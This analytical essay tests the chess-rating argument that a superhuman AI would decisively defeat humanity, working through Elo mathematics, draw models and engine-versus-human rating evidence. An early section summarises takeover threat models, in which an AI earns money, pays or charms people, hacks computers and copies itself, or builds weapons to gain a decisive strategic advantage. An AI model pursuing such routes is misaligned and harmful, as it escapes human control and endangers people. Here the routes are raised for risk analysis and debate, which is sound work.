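# Rating gaps, win probabilities and decisive advantage in open-ended conflict

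## The argument from game ratings to real-world victory

A rating is a number that sums up a player's past results and is used to forecast future ones. The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. The federation adopted it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970. Many other sports, board games and video games now use versions of it. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, only a few if the higher-rated player won and many if there was an upset. The difference between two players' ratings, called the rating gap, gives each player an expected score for their next game. This is the player's forecast average result, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of about 0.64, and a player with a 200-point lead about 0.76.

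Chess programs are now rated so far above the best humans that a human has almost no chance against them. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence take this as a model of what would happen if a machine with far greater general ability than humans came into conflict with humanity.

### Ratings and the terms of games

A rating has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. In April 2018 the chess master Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2366 on FIDE's list and 2473 on the American one. Forecasts depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every FIDE rating would not change them. On FIDE's scale a strong master is rated about 2200, an International Master about 2400 and most grandmasters 2500 or more. The record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014 and again in 2019.

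Ratings also predict results without explaining them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, makes this point in a fictional dialogue, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. A club player named Mr. Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. His neighbour Tessa looks up the odds and tells him that he would need a rating of about 2330 to have that chance against an opponent rated 2400, and his rating is not that high. Humman protests that chess players don't have a little engine in their heads with a single number on it. Tessa agrees, but replies that Elo ratings only require results to be mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will probably beat C.

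To explain what might underlie a rating gap, she then pictures an arrow at every position that could arise between two players, showing whose move would probably be better and by how much. The arrows do not all point the same way, because one player may handle knights well and the other endgames. But if nine in ten favour the same player (an illustrative figure of Tessa's, not a measurement), one number will forecast the results quite well. That number already averages in the effects of bad sleep and favourite openings. The rating gap can be used to predict how often a player should score, but not how he will do it.

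A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, as in a tennis final. It has full information if both sides can see everything about the current position, as in Go. A bounded game has fixed rules, a known list of legal moves and a defined end. Chess is bounded because its rules fix the starting pieces, how they move and when the game ends. In an open-ended conflict, the moves, participants, stakes and stopping point are not fixed in advance. The Second World War was open-ended, since states entered it midway and the United States ended it with the atomic bomb, which no army had at the start. Nearly all the comparisons below come from chess, which is zero-sum and bounded and has full information.

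### The four premises

Proponents mostly give the argument as a quick comparison. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. An AI could stand many hundreds of rating points above the best humans in strategic skill.
2. A gap of that size makes victory nearly certain.
3. Real conflict resembles a game in the respects that matter.
4. Victory in such a conflict would be decisive.

It would follow that humanity would almost certainly lose any conflict with such an AI and would not get a second chance.

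Chess provides a precedent for the size of the gap. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post from 2026, puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at 3700. That is more than 800 points above Carlsen's record, which in theory makes Stockfish about a 100 to 1 favourite over Carlsen at his peak. According to the research blog Windows on Theory, even the best human players cannot meaningfully compete with software on an ordinary laptop. Nobody keeps a rating list for general strategic skill, so claims of a gap of hundreds of points rest on an analogy with chess and need other support. Tessa argues that the width of a woman's hips limits the size of the human brain, which has to run on about twenty watts, while a machine could fill a large building and draw on nuclear power. It might absorb the scientific literature in an hour, or split into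 a thousand copies that share what they learn. She adds that most arguments against the possibility of superhuman intelligence prove too much, since they would also show that a human cannot be smarter than a squirrel.

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a critic of the argument, gives figures for how close to certain a "nearly certain" win is. Titotal estimates his own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale. By the Elo formula, he would have 1 chance in 500 of beating a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 of beating Carlsen at 2853, and 1 in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14 at an estimated 3549. He calls such estimates crude for very large differences in skill, and suspects that his real chance against Stockfish is about the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code.

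*AI can win a conflict against us*, an explainer from the volunteer project AISafety.info, argues that real conflict need only resemble chess in having a large and complex space of strategies, including some surprisingly good ones. Noughts and crosses has so few strategies that a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. The explainer considers the real world easily complex enough. An AI could make money in financial markets, pay or charm people into helping it, break into computers and copy itself onto them, or develop new weapons in laboratories to which hired humans gave it access. It could also do several of these at once, or something nobody has thought of. The explainer mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions anonymously and could have done so without being human.

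According to the same text, people would not recover from a successful takeover. It would probably deprive them of most of what they value about the future, for example by killing everyone. To take over, an AI would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

### Who makes the comparison, and in what words

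Shapira's *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* calls Robert Miles the most popular AI safety educator on YouTube. Miles has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur trying to beat a grandmaster. In titotal's account, Miles thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". The quotation is second-hand, and titotal disagrees with it.

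Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the most widely read case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6* gives that chapter's title as "We'd Lose", and one question the chapter takes up is how AI could beat humanity in a fight. The book's description on the catalogue site Bookrastinating says that in a conflict a superintelligence "would crush us", and that the contest would not be close. Understanding AI's critical review, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, reports that the book returns to chess repeatedly. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that almost everything about the future of AI is hard to foresee except for "one easy call", that by default the builders of a superhuman AI lose control of it.

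AISafety.info's explainer discusses animals before chess. It argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter, and that all the world's chimpanzees would still lose to us if they banded together, even if they matched our numbers. The explainer defines intelligence as whatever goes into making effective decisions, not just cleverness at puzzles.

Some people who use the comparison stop short of the strongest conclusion. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a program DeepMind revealed in 2017, which learned chess without any human games and decisively beat the Stockfish of the time after less than 24 hours of training. The post's author would bet his life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters together, even if they had a day to agree on each move, yet he heads the passage "superintelligence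 is not omnipotence". *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that Stockfish wins without understanding every position better than every human does, so an AI might fall short of humans in some fields and still prevail "in a fight for control of the future". Similarly, Tessa tells Humman she doubts that a powerful alien mind would have to win every mental contest, every time, to take over the world.

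### Predicting the loss without predicting the moves

Asked how exactly the AI would win, Yudkowsky and Soares's side answers that one can know the result of a contest without knowing its course. Much of the argument's force depends on that answer. MIRI's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a supplement to the book's first chapter, uses Stockfish 17 as its example. A person playing the program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could do so reliably could make those moves himself and play at least as well. But "it's easy to predict that it will win". MIRI extends this to machines that steer events in the world, arguing that the smarter they are, the harder it becomes to predict what they will do and the easier to predict that they will achieve their goals. The AISafety.info explainer makes the same point with Carlsen in place of the program.

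In a footnote, MIRI addresses why someone can forecast the outcome of a chess game without forecasting the moves, even though the rules are fully known and the outcome follows strictly from the moves. MIRI explains that the rules determine a vast structure of possible games, and no player, including Stockfish, can examine all of it. A stronger player knows more truths about that structure.

Suppose an amateur judges a position to be level, and Stockfish then gives up a knight for no reason he can see. The move looks like a blunder to him, but because Stockfish made it, he should conclude that the sacrifice probably works through some consequence of the rules that he has missed. His belief about the result therefore includes information that his best guesses about particular moves lack.

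Humman's game shows how this feels from the losing side. He thinks the game is undecided until he loses his last rook, and he attributes his defeat to luck. The visiting master is playing two other people and editing an essay at the same time, and holds back so that the game won't end too quickly. Anyone in the town who knew both players' strength could have named the winner beforehand, but Humman could not have done so by looking at the board ten moves from the end.

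Proponents conclude that a step-by-step story of an AI takeover is at most an illustration. Any particular story will probably be wrong, and an unconvincing story is little evidence about who would win, just as an amateur's chances against Carlsen don't improve because he can't guess Carlsen's plan. The inference does need some independent reason to think the opponent is stronger at the contest in question. In chess, that reason comes from thousands of recorded games. For an AI against humanity, it would have to come from considerations like Tessa's about brains and machines, or from the AI's performance at other tasks.

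### The objections

Critics have disputed every step of the argument, and some of these critics accept that machines may become much smarter than humans.

- An expected score is not a chance of winning: a player who scores 75% may win three games in four, or win half and draw the other half.
- Forecasts for very large gaps stretch the rating formula, which titotal already calls crude at such distances, and no past games exist between humanity and a superhuman AI.
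- With enough extra material a weak player can beat a much stronger one, and humanity would begin with far greater resources than a rogue AI.
- Chess has full information, whereas in war, as Understanding AI argues, generals know so little beforehand that events surprise even the best of them.
- The rules of the physical world are neither simple nor fully known, so that even a very intelligent planner may have to wait for slow experiments, though titotal grants that the wider choice of strategies favours the more intelligent side.
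- History does not show the cleverest people ending up in charge: Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, and neither gained much political power from it.
- People can refuse a contest, strike a bargain or find allies, including other AIs, much as a chess player who secretly ran his own copy of the engine would have about an even chance against it.
- To outthink an opponent is not yet to dominate the world, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of folding two capacities, understanding the world and acting on it, into a single idea of intelligence.

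## From a rating gap to a win probability

The claim that a gap of many hundreds of points makes victory nearly certain comes from a short formula. For a rating gap of D points, the favourite's expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and the underdog's is 1 − E. When D is 0, the power of ten equals 1 and each player expects half a point. When D is 400 it equals one tenth, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.909. Solving the equation for D turns a result back into a gap:

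D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E))

A player who scores 75% against an opponent is therefore performing 191 points better. The formula gives no rating gap for a perfect score, because it would require dividing by zero. Winning every game shows that the gap is large, but not how large. In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) lists a notional 800 points for a perfect score and calls the true value indeterminate.

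### Where the formula comes from

The formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests and other comparisons between two things at a time. Every player has a strength, which is a positive number. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is A's share of the total:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

So a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. An Elo rating R is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, a = 10^(R/400). Every 400 points multiply the strength by ten. Putting these powers of ten into the fraction and dividing top and bottom by a gives the formula for E.

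The odds ratio, which is the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, is a/b, or 10^(D/400). Rating gaps add along a chain of players, so odds ratios multiply. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, imagines a game without draws in which A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Each odds ratio is 4 to 1 and each gap is 241 points. The gap between A and C is then 482 points and the odds ratio is 16 to 1, so A's chance of beating C is 16/17, or 94.1%. For five such steps, the formula gives a gap of 1,204 points and an odds ratio of 1,024 to 1, even if the top and bottom players have never met. Because it uses only one number per player, the formula also cannot represent intransitivity, where A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A.

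Arpad Elo started from a different picture. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) observed that players have good days and bad ones, so the stronger player does not always outperform the weaker. Suppose each player's performance in a game is his rating plus a random deviation, and the better performance wins. Elo assumed that the deviations follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points. About two thirds of a player's performances then fall within 200 points of his rating. Elo conceded that performance in a single game is an abstraction that nobody can measure objectively, but the assumption is enough to calculate with. The difference between two independent performances has a standard deviation of 200 × √2, or about 283 points, and the favourite's expected score is

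E = Φ(D / 283)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre.

In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg derives the modern formula from the same picture by replacing the bell curve with a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the side of good performances. If A's performances follow a Gumbel curve that peaks at his rating R and has scale β, the chance that he performs below a level x is exp(−a·e^(−x/β)), where a = e^(R/β). The same holds for B, with b in place of a. The chance that A outperforms B is the sum, over every level x that A might reach, of the probability that A performs at x times the chance that B falls below it. Writing t for e^(−x/β) turns this sum into the integral of a·e^(−(a+b)t) from t = 0 to infinity, which equals the Bradley–Terry fraction a/(a + b). Setting β to 400/ln 10, about 174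 points, makes a equal to 10^(R/400), which gives the same formula as the earlier derivation.

On these assumptions, a player rated 2500 performs between 2229 and 3049 about 95% of the time. Berg calls the model restrictive because it has no draws and gives every player the same spread, although strong players might well be steadier than weak ones. He still finds its approximations fairly reasonable.

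### Two curves and their tails

The modern formula is the logistic curve. It hardly differs from Elo's normal curve for the rating gaps that usually occur in tournaments, but the two diverge quickly at larger gaps.

| Rating gap | Favourite's expected score, logistic | Favourite's expected score, normal | Underdog's score, logistic | Underdog's score, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 point in 2.8 games | 1 in 2.8 |
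| 200 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 in 4.2 | 1 in 4.2 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 13 |
| 600 | 0.969 | 0.983 | 1 in 33 | 1 in 59 |
| 800 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.9998 | 1 in 317 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 90,000 |

The difference between the curves doesn't matter for predicting whether the favourite will win the next game, but it does for estimating how often upsets happen. At a gap of 1,200 points, the two estimates differ by a factor of 90. Rounding also matters at this gap. FIDE's version of the normal curve, which Labelle reproduces, has a standard deviation of 285.7 points instead of the exact 282.8, and that alone changes the estimated chance of an upset from 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 75,000.

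The gaps between chess engines and people lie in this part of the table or beyond it. The logistic curve gives Stockfish an advantage of about 100 to 1 over Carlsen at his peak, while the normal curve gives more than 500 to 1. Titotal's figure of 1 chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 is also logistic, and the normal curve changes it to about 1 in 400 million billion.

Labelle offers a mathematical case for each curve. For the logistic, he argues that odds ratios should multiply, as in the example of A, B and C. His case for the normal curve treats a game as a best-of-n series of many tiny contests. A wins each tiny contest against B with a chance slightly above 50%, B has the same small edge over C, and A's edge over C is twice as large. If the series is long enough for A to beat B in 80% of games, A beats C in 95.4%, compared with 94.1% under the logistic curve. If the series instead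 continues until one player leads by a fixed margin, the logistic curve fits perfectly. It isn't obvious which kind of series a chess game resembles. Labelle says he doesn't know which curve to choose, though he notes that many people find the logistic more accurate in practice.

Elo knew about the weakness in the tail. He wrote that large errors seem to occur more often in a long series of measurements than the normal distribution predicts, and he described another curve, almost indistinguishable from the normal in most cases, as the better fit. If the same is true of chess performances, the normal curve gives underdogs too low an expected score. FIDE still uses Elo's table of normal probabilities. Its handbook gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.92 at a gap of 400 points and 1.00 at any gap above 735 points. At 735 points, the logistic curve still gives the underdog one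 point in 70 games.

### Taking out the draws

An expected score counts half of every draw, so

E = P(win) + P(draw)/2

and therefore

P(win) = E − P(draw)/2

The underdog's chance of winning is 1 − E − P(draw)/2. Elo's formula supplies E but contains nothing about draws.

To split the score one needs a separate model of draws, and Berg fitted one to games between human players rated roughly 2000 to 2800:

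logit P(draw) = −1.627 + 0.0006955 × (White's rating) − 0.004668 × (rating gap)

The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. Draws become more common as the players get stronger and rarer as the rating gap widens. For a player rated 2800 who has White against a player rated 2400, the right-hand side is −1.547, so the odds of a draw are 0.213 and the probability is 17.6%. Subtracting half of that, 8.8%, from the favourite's expected score of 90.9% gives a win probability of about 82%. The underdog's expected score of 9.1% comes almost entirely from draws, and he wins about 3 games in 1,000.

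Other draw models give different probabilities of a win, draw and loss for the same pairing. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used 7,674,837 games from FIDE tournaments between January 2016 and April 2023. He fitted one S-shaped curve to White's wins and another to Black's, and counted the remaining games as draws. Labelle estimates that counting every draw as a defeat for the weaker player would lower that player's rating by the value of 0.6 pawns, or about 204 points when the two players average 2600. He then calculates the probability of a draw from the change in expected score. The table applies each model to a 2800 player against a 2400 player.

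| Model | Favourite has | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elo formula with Berg's draws | White | 82% | 18% | 0.3% |
| Elo formula with Berg's draws | Black | 84% | 14% | 2.1% |
| Milvang | White | 82% | 16% | 1.8% |
| Milvang | Black | 73% | 24% | 3.1% |
| Labelle | either | 86% | 13% | 1.7% |

The favourite's win probability is 73% to 86%, well below 91% in every row. The chance of an outright upset is much less certain and varies tenfold. Berg's two rows also wrongly have the favourite winning more often with Black than with White, because the Elo formula doesn't account for who moves first and the draw model does. Adding the usual bonus for White to the formula makes things worse, because the underdog's chance of winning with Black then falls below zero. The formula and the draw model each fit their own data tolerably, but combining them gives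 wrong results when an upset is very unlikely. Milvang's model avoids this because he fitted wins for both colours directly. He considers it good for ratings between 1600 and 2400 and only fairly good up to 2600, where he had fewer games. He also suggests that a steeper curve may suit players at that level, which would raise the favourite's win probability to 85% with White and 75% with Black.

The level of play matters as well as the rating gap. In Milvang's data, 22% of games end in draws when the two players' ratings average 1800, and 40% when they average 2400. When a player rated 2500 has White against one rated 2300, White wins 69.3% of the games, Black wins 13.4% and 17.3% are draws.

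### Testing the formula on people and engines

Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games played since 1990 by humans rated 2000 or higher. For each game, he subtracted White's expected score from White's actual score. These errors would average zero if the formula were right, but they averaged 0.0407, with a standard error of 0.000238. White therefore scores about four percentage points more than predicted because of the first-move advantage. Berg found that adding 35 points to White's rating in every game removes this error. Milvang puts White's advantage at 19 rating points for games in which the players' ratings average 1800 and 36 points for those in which they average 2400.

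Berg then used a linear regression to test whether the errors depend on White's rating and on the rating gap. Both effects are small compared with the first-move advantage in an ordinary game, but human favourites score less than the formula predicts, and this shortfall grows with the gap. When White is rated 417 points above Black, the shortfall cancels the whole benefit of moving first.

Berg gives the example of a player rated 2400 who has White against Carlsen, rated 2872. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.06. Berg's regression adds 0.09, raising it to 0.15, which is what the formula would give a player rated 2573. Some of the increase comes from having White, but most comes from being the underdog. Berg warns that the estimate may be less accurate for someone of Carlsen's strength, because top players seldom enter tournaments where they could meet much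 weaker opponents. A straight-line regression fitted mainly to moderate gaps is also, by itself, weak evidence about very large ones.

For engines the result reverses, and favourites do better than the formula predicts. Berg took nearly 100,000 games from the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a website that runs matches between programs, and kept to engines rated above 2900. These engines comprised 88 programs in more than 700 versions, the highest rated 3496. White's advantage was similar, at 39 points. An engine rated 3400 with White against one rated 3200 plays as if it had 119 extra points, which raises its expected score from 0.76 to 0.86. First-move advantage accounts for only about a third of those points.

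Berg does not explain the reversal. Part of the human shortfall may come from error in the ratings. A person's rating lags behind changes in his play, so some players are stronger than their ratings suggest and others weaker, and the rating gap then exaggerates the real gap in strength. Labelle expects the same effect in ratings for Go. A particular version of an engine, by contrast, stays at the same strength. But accurate ratings would only bring the engines' results up to the curve, and Berg found them above it.

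Whatever the cause, in Berg's data it depends on who is playing whether the formula overstates the favourite's chances or the underdog's. Neither of his samples includes games between an engine and a person.

Draw rates also differ between humans and engines. Equally rated humans draw 35% to 55% of their games, and about half at ratings of 2500 and above. Equally rated engines draw 46% to 84%, and the share rises with strength, perhaps because perfect play leads to a draw.

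### Sonas and the straight line

The best-known critic of FIDE's expected scores is Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised the federation on its ratings. In *The Sonas Rating Formula*, Sonas (2002) plotted 266,000 games from 1994 to 2001 and found that a straight line fitted them better than Elo's curve:

White's expected score = 0.541767 + 0.001164 × (White's rating − Black's rating)

He treated any advantage above 390 points as 390 and any deficit beyond 460 as 460, so expected scores could not go above 100% or below 0%. With equal ratings, White's expected score is 54%. Averaged over both colours, the expected score for a player with a 100-point lead is a little over 61%, compared with 64% in Elo's table.

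Strong players lose rating points because of this difference. Someone rated 2600 who scores 12.5 out of 20 against an opponent rated 2500 has done slightly better than such favourites usually do, yet loses about three points because the expected score in the table is 12.8. Sonas estimated that Garry Kasparov lost about 15 points this way in 2000.

Elo had noted that his curve is nearly straight for rating gaps of up to 300 points. The line and the curve diverge at larger gaps, and at around 400 points the straight line predicts that the favourite will win every game. Sonas had too few games with gaps beyond 350 points to test that prediction.

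Sonas withdrew the proposal nine years later. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) used 1.54 million games, nearly all those FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010, and the S-shape was clearly visible in the results. He concluded that the straight line had appeared because his earlier data covered only the strongest players. He could reproduce it by discarding every game with a player rated below 2200.

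Favourites still scored less than the table predicted. Players 240 points ahead scored 76% instead of 80%, and players 180 points ahead scored 70% instead of 73%. Sonas found that multiplying every gap by 5/6 before consulting the table made the predictions match the results. On the logistic curve, that correction would turn a gap of 1,200 points into one of 1,000 and raise the underdog's expected score from 1 in 1,001 to 1 in 317.

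Sonas also looked into whether chess is so chaotic that no one, however strong, could score above some fixed percentage. He found no sign of such a ceiling below 98%. Favourites with rating leads of 700 to 900 points scored between 98% and 100%, though he saw some evidence that scores stop rising at about 99% once the lead reaches 800. Few games were played with leads this large. For example, there were only 53 with a lead of exactly 700 points, in which the favourites scored 98.1%.

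By 2024 the problem had worsened. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) reported that players rated 200 points above their opponents had scored only 68% over the previous five years, the score the table predicts for a lead of 133 points. Players rated 1000 scored 19% against players rated 1400, although the table predicted 8%. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, actual differences in results were only about 60% as large as the ratings implied, though results among masters were closer to the predictions.

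Sonas traced the distortion mainly to the way FIDE calculated first ratings. Many newcomers, often children, entered the list with ratings below their true strength and took points from established players, who then took points from others. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the lower part of its scale by raising every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance to 2000, so a player rated 1000 moved to 1400.

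An adjustment like this can greatly change a calculated chance. If titotal's estimate of his own rating, 1100, is on the old scale, it becomes 1460 on the new one. His chance against Carlsen under the logistic formula then rises from 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 3,000, although neither man's play has changed.

### The 400-point rule

Rating bodies have long limited their use of the extreme end of the curve. FIDE updates a player's rating after a game by adding K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Under the 400-point rule, it counts any larger gap as 400, so E never exceeds 0.92 and a win always earns such a player at least 0.8 points. The limit was once 350. The United States federation also used 350 when it calculated ratings by hand, and Elo considered the resulting bias tolerable for most purposes. The rule is a bookkeeping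 convention and doesn't imply that underdogs score 8% at every gap above 400 points. Sonas's 2011 data show that they don't.

It does affect the ratings used in the formula, though. Favourites who score more than 92% against much weaker opponents gain points for results that the full curve would have predicted. A reader commenting on Sonas's 2011 article suggested that this alone might explain why the ratings had spread too far apart.

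FIDE has changed the rule several times. Between January 2022 and February 2024, a player could benefit from it in only one game per tournament, according to *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*. FIDE then lifted that restriction. In September 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura won all 11 of his rated games in the Louisiana and Iowa state championships against players rated 2250 or lower. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that he gained nine points, although he was playing to reach the 40 games he needed to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title.

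The FIDE Council responded by amending the rule. Since 1 October 2025 the 400-point rule has applied only to players rated below 2650, and FIDE uses the full gap for the roughly 70 players at or above that level. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) records that Nakamura won his next such event with 5.5 points out of 6 but lost 3.4 rating points under the amended rule. Rapid and blitz chess have separate ratings, and FIDE (2024) had already decided not to rate a game in either if the gap is 600 points or more and one player is above 2600.

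The amendment makes elite ratings depend on the end of the table where the underdog's expected score rounds to zero. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) quotes Sonas, who explains that a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 1.00 against a player rated 1900, so he gains nothing from a win and loses five points for a draw or ten for a defeat. Sonas thinks limits of 500 or 600 points, with expected scores of 96% or 98%, would probably have been closer to reality.

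His evidence is a set of 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points, or 96.5%, and the underdogs scored seven. If the typical gap was about 750 rating points, the logistic curve would have given the underdogs between two and three points, and the normal curve less than one. FIDE's later compression of its scale explains little of the difference, since it would have raised an opponent rated 1900 by only 40 points.

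## Why large gaps cannot simply be extrapolated

Sonas could test the formula at a gap of about 750 points only because the weaker players sometimes won or drew. If the stronger player wins every match, the results set only a minimum for the gap. Larger gaps have to be estimated from matches between other players, using assumptions that do not hold in every game.

### What a run of wins can show

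Suppose a favourite wins n independent games in a row. If p is his chance of winning each one, the chance of the whole run is p^n. By the usual statistical convention, any p that makes the run less than 5% likely is too low, which leaves

p ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

For a player with 100 wins, the lower limit on the win probability is 0.97, so he could still fail to win 3% of his games. An expected score of 0.97 corresponds to a rating gap of about 600 points.

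| Wins in a row | Failure rate still possible | Smallest gap consistent with the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 183 |
| 20 | 14% | 317 |
| 100 | 3% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1,009 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1,409 |

Each additional 400 points in a rating gap takes about ten times as many wins to confirm. Stockfish 14 would have to beat titotal nearly four million times in a row to confirm that his chance against it is no better than 1 in 1.3 million.

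Matches between top programs and top humans are much shorter than that. ELF OpenGo, a program for the board game Go, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) use a slightly stricter test than the one above and calculate that this record supports only a win rate of at least 83%, or a gap of at least 277 points. They still assume that the program would beat the strongest living player at least 90% of the time and place it 400 points above him, but concede that the statistics do not fully justify this.

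### Chained ratings

Raters get beyond such limits by adding up the gaps between intermediate players. Wang and colleagues did this for KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and judges positions, with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

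The estimate started from ELF OpenGo, at 400 points above the top human's 3845. A later version of ELF was put 150 points higher, and an early KataGo was assumed to equal it. Cutting the early KataGo's search from 80,000 visits to 1,600 lowered its rating by an estimated 834 points. A newer KataGo with no search won 27 of 3,200 games against the reduced version, which placed it another 823 points lower, at 2738, the level of a weak professional. Giving the newer KataGo 512 visits of search raised its rating by 1,762 points to 4500, more than 600 above the top human.

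Only the first link in this chain involves games against people. The estimate for KataGo without search roughly agrees with separate evidence, since similar versions rank alongside leading European players on a public Go server, but there is no such check on the figure of 4500.

The same paper also shows how far chained ratings can disagree. Wang and colleagues wanted to know the strength of a copy of AlphaZero that had never played a human or KataGo. It had, however, played two weak programs whose approximate human level was known. One of them, Pachi, had played it at two search settings. The calculation gave three answers:

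| Link to human ratings | Gap below the AlphaZero copy | AlphaZero copy's estimated rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pachi, less search | 1,868 | 3813 |
| Pachi, more search | 1,230 | 3419 |
| GnuGo | 2,099 | 3174 |

The AlphaZero copy would score 45% against the top-rated human on the highest estimate and 2% on the lowest. A fourth estimate, which relied on the program AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, put the AlphaZero copy slightly above Lee. But a 4–1 result is weak evidence. By the stricter test, it is consistent with AlphaGo being anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to more than 900 points stronger.

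Chess has the same problem. Stockfish's rating comes from games against other programs, and Carlsen's from games against people. Many games within each pool determine the rating differences between its players, but only games between people and programs can determine the distance between the two pools. Very few top players have met a modern engine in serious games on equal terms. In Berg's data, engine favourites also score more than the formula predicts and human favourites score less, so a 400-point gap may not mean the same thing in both pools.

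Stockfish is still likely to be stronger than Carlsen, but a lead of at least several hundred points is much better supported than any particular figure in the thousands.

### Games with ceilings

Even an accurate rating cannot rise forever if a game has a best way to play. In noughts and crosses, a careful child and a superintelligence would have the same rating, because both can play perfectly.

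Chess shows signs of a similar limit when the players are strong enough. In correspondence chess, players may have weeks for a move and usually consult engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top players end in draws. In 149,731 correspondence games between players rated exactly 50 points apart, the odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating, and levelled off slightly at the top, where draws were already close to inevitable. Glickman attributes this to the difficulty, even for the strongest player, of gaining a meaningful advantage when both sides make near-optimal moves.

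His rating system, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted in 2023, gives draws a term of their own. If two players have strengths a and b with an average of m, then, leaving aside the advantage of playing White,

win : draw : loss = e^a : e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)m) : e^b

The constant β₀ sets how common draws are overall, and β₁ sets how quickly they increase as players get stronger. If β₁ is positive and both players improve by the same amount, the ratio of wins to losses stays the same but a larger share of games are drawn, so the favourite's expected score falls towards one half.

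Frequent draws shrink Elo gaps. If a player wins ten of every eleven decisive games against an opponent and they never draw, the gap between them is 400 points. If 95% of their games are draws, his expected score is only 0.52 and the gap is 14 points. Even if he won every decisive game, it would be only 17. Glickman found that the federation's old Elo-based system had stopped separating its best players for this reason.

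A ceiling limits how far a machine can get ahead of humans only if humans are already near it, and how near they are depends on the game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of an AlphaZero-style program on Hex, a game without draws in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest on which an existing program plays perfectly. While the programs were still improving, ten times as much computing power added about 500 rating points, so a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games. On the 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took less than three hours of training on one graphics card, and more computing power could not raise the rating any further.

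The rating gap between random and perfect play grew with every increase in board size, by 500 points a step according to Jones's text and about 270 according to his fitted curve. Either figure favours the proponents, who hold that the real world is vastly more complex than any board game, because it implies a much wider range of skill in larger games. But neither figure shows how far people are below perfect play. Some large problems may still have parts, like noughts and crosses, where competent people already do about as well as possible.

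### Gaps that do not add up

Chaining also assumes that rating gaps add, as they do in the formula. This is a stronger assumption than transitivity, which determines who the favourite is but not by how much. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) proves that transitivity does not imply additivity. It describes a family of three-player games that are perfectly transitive but in which Elo can still rank the players in the wrong order.

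In the following example from that family, each row shows a player's chance of beating each of the others. The ratings are the values Elo would converge to if every pair played equally often, with C's rating set at zero.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 155 |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 1.40 | 231 |
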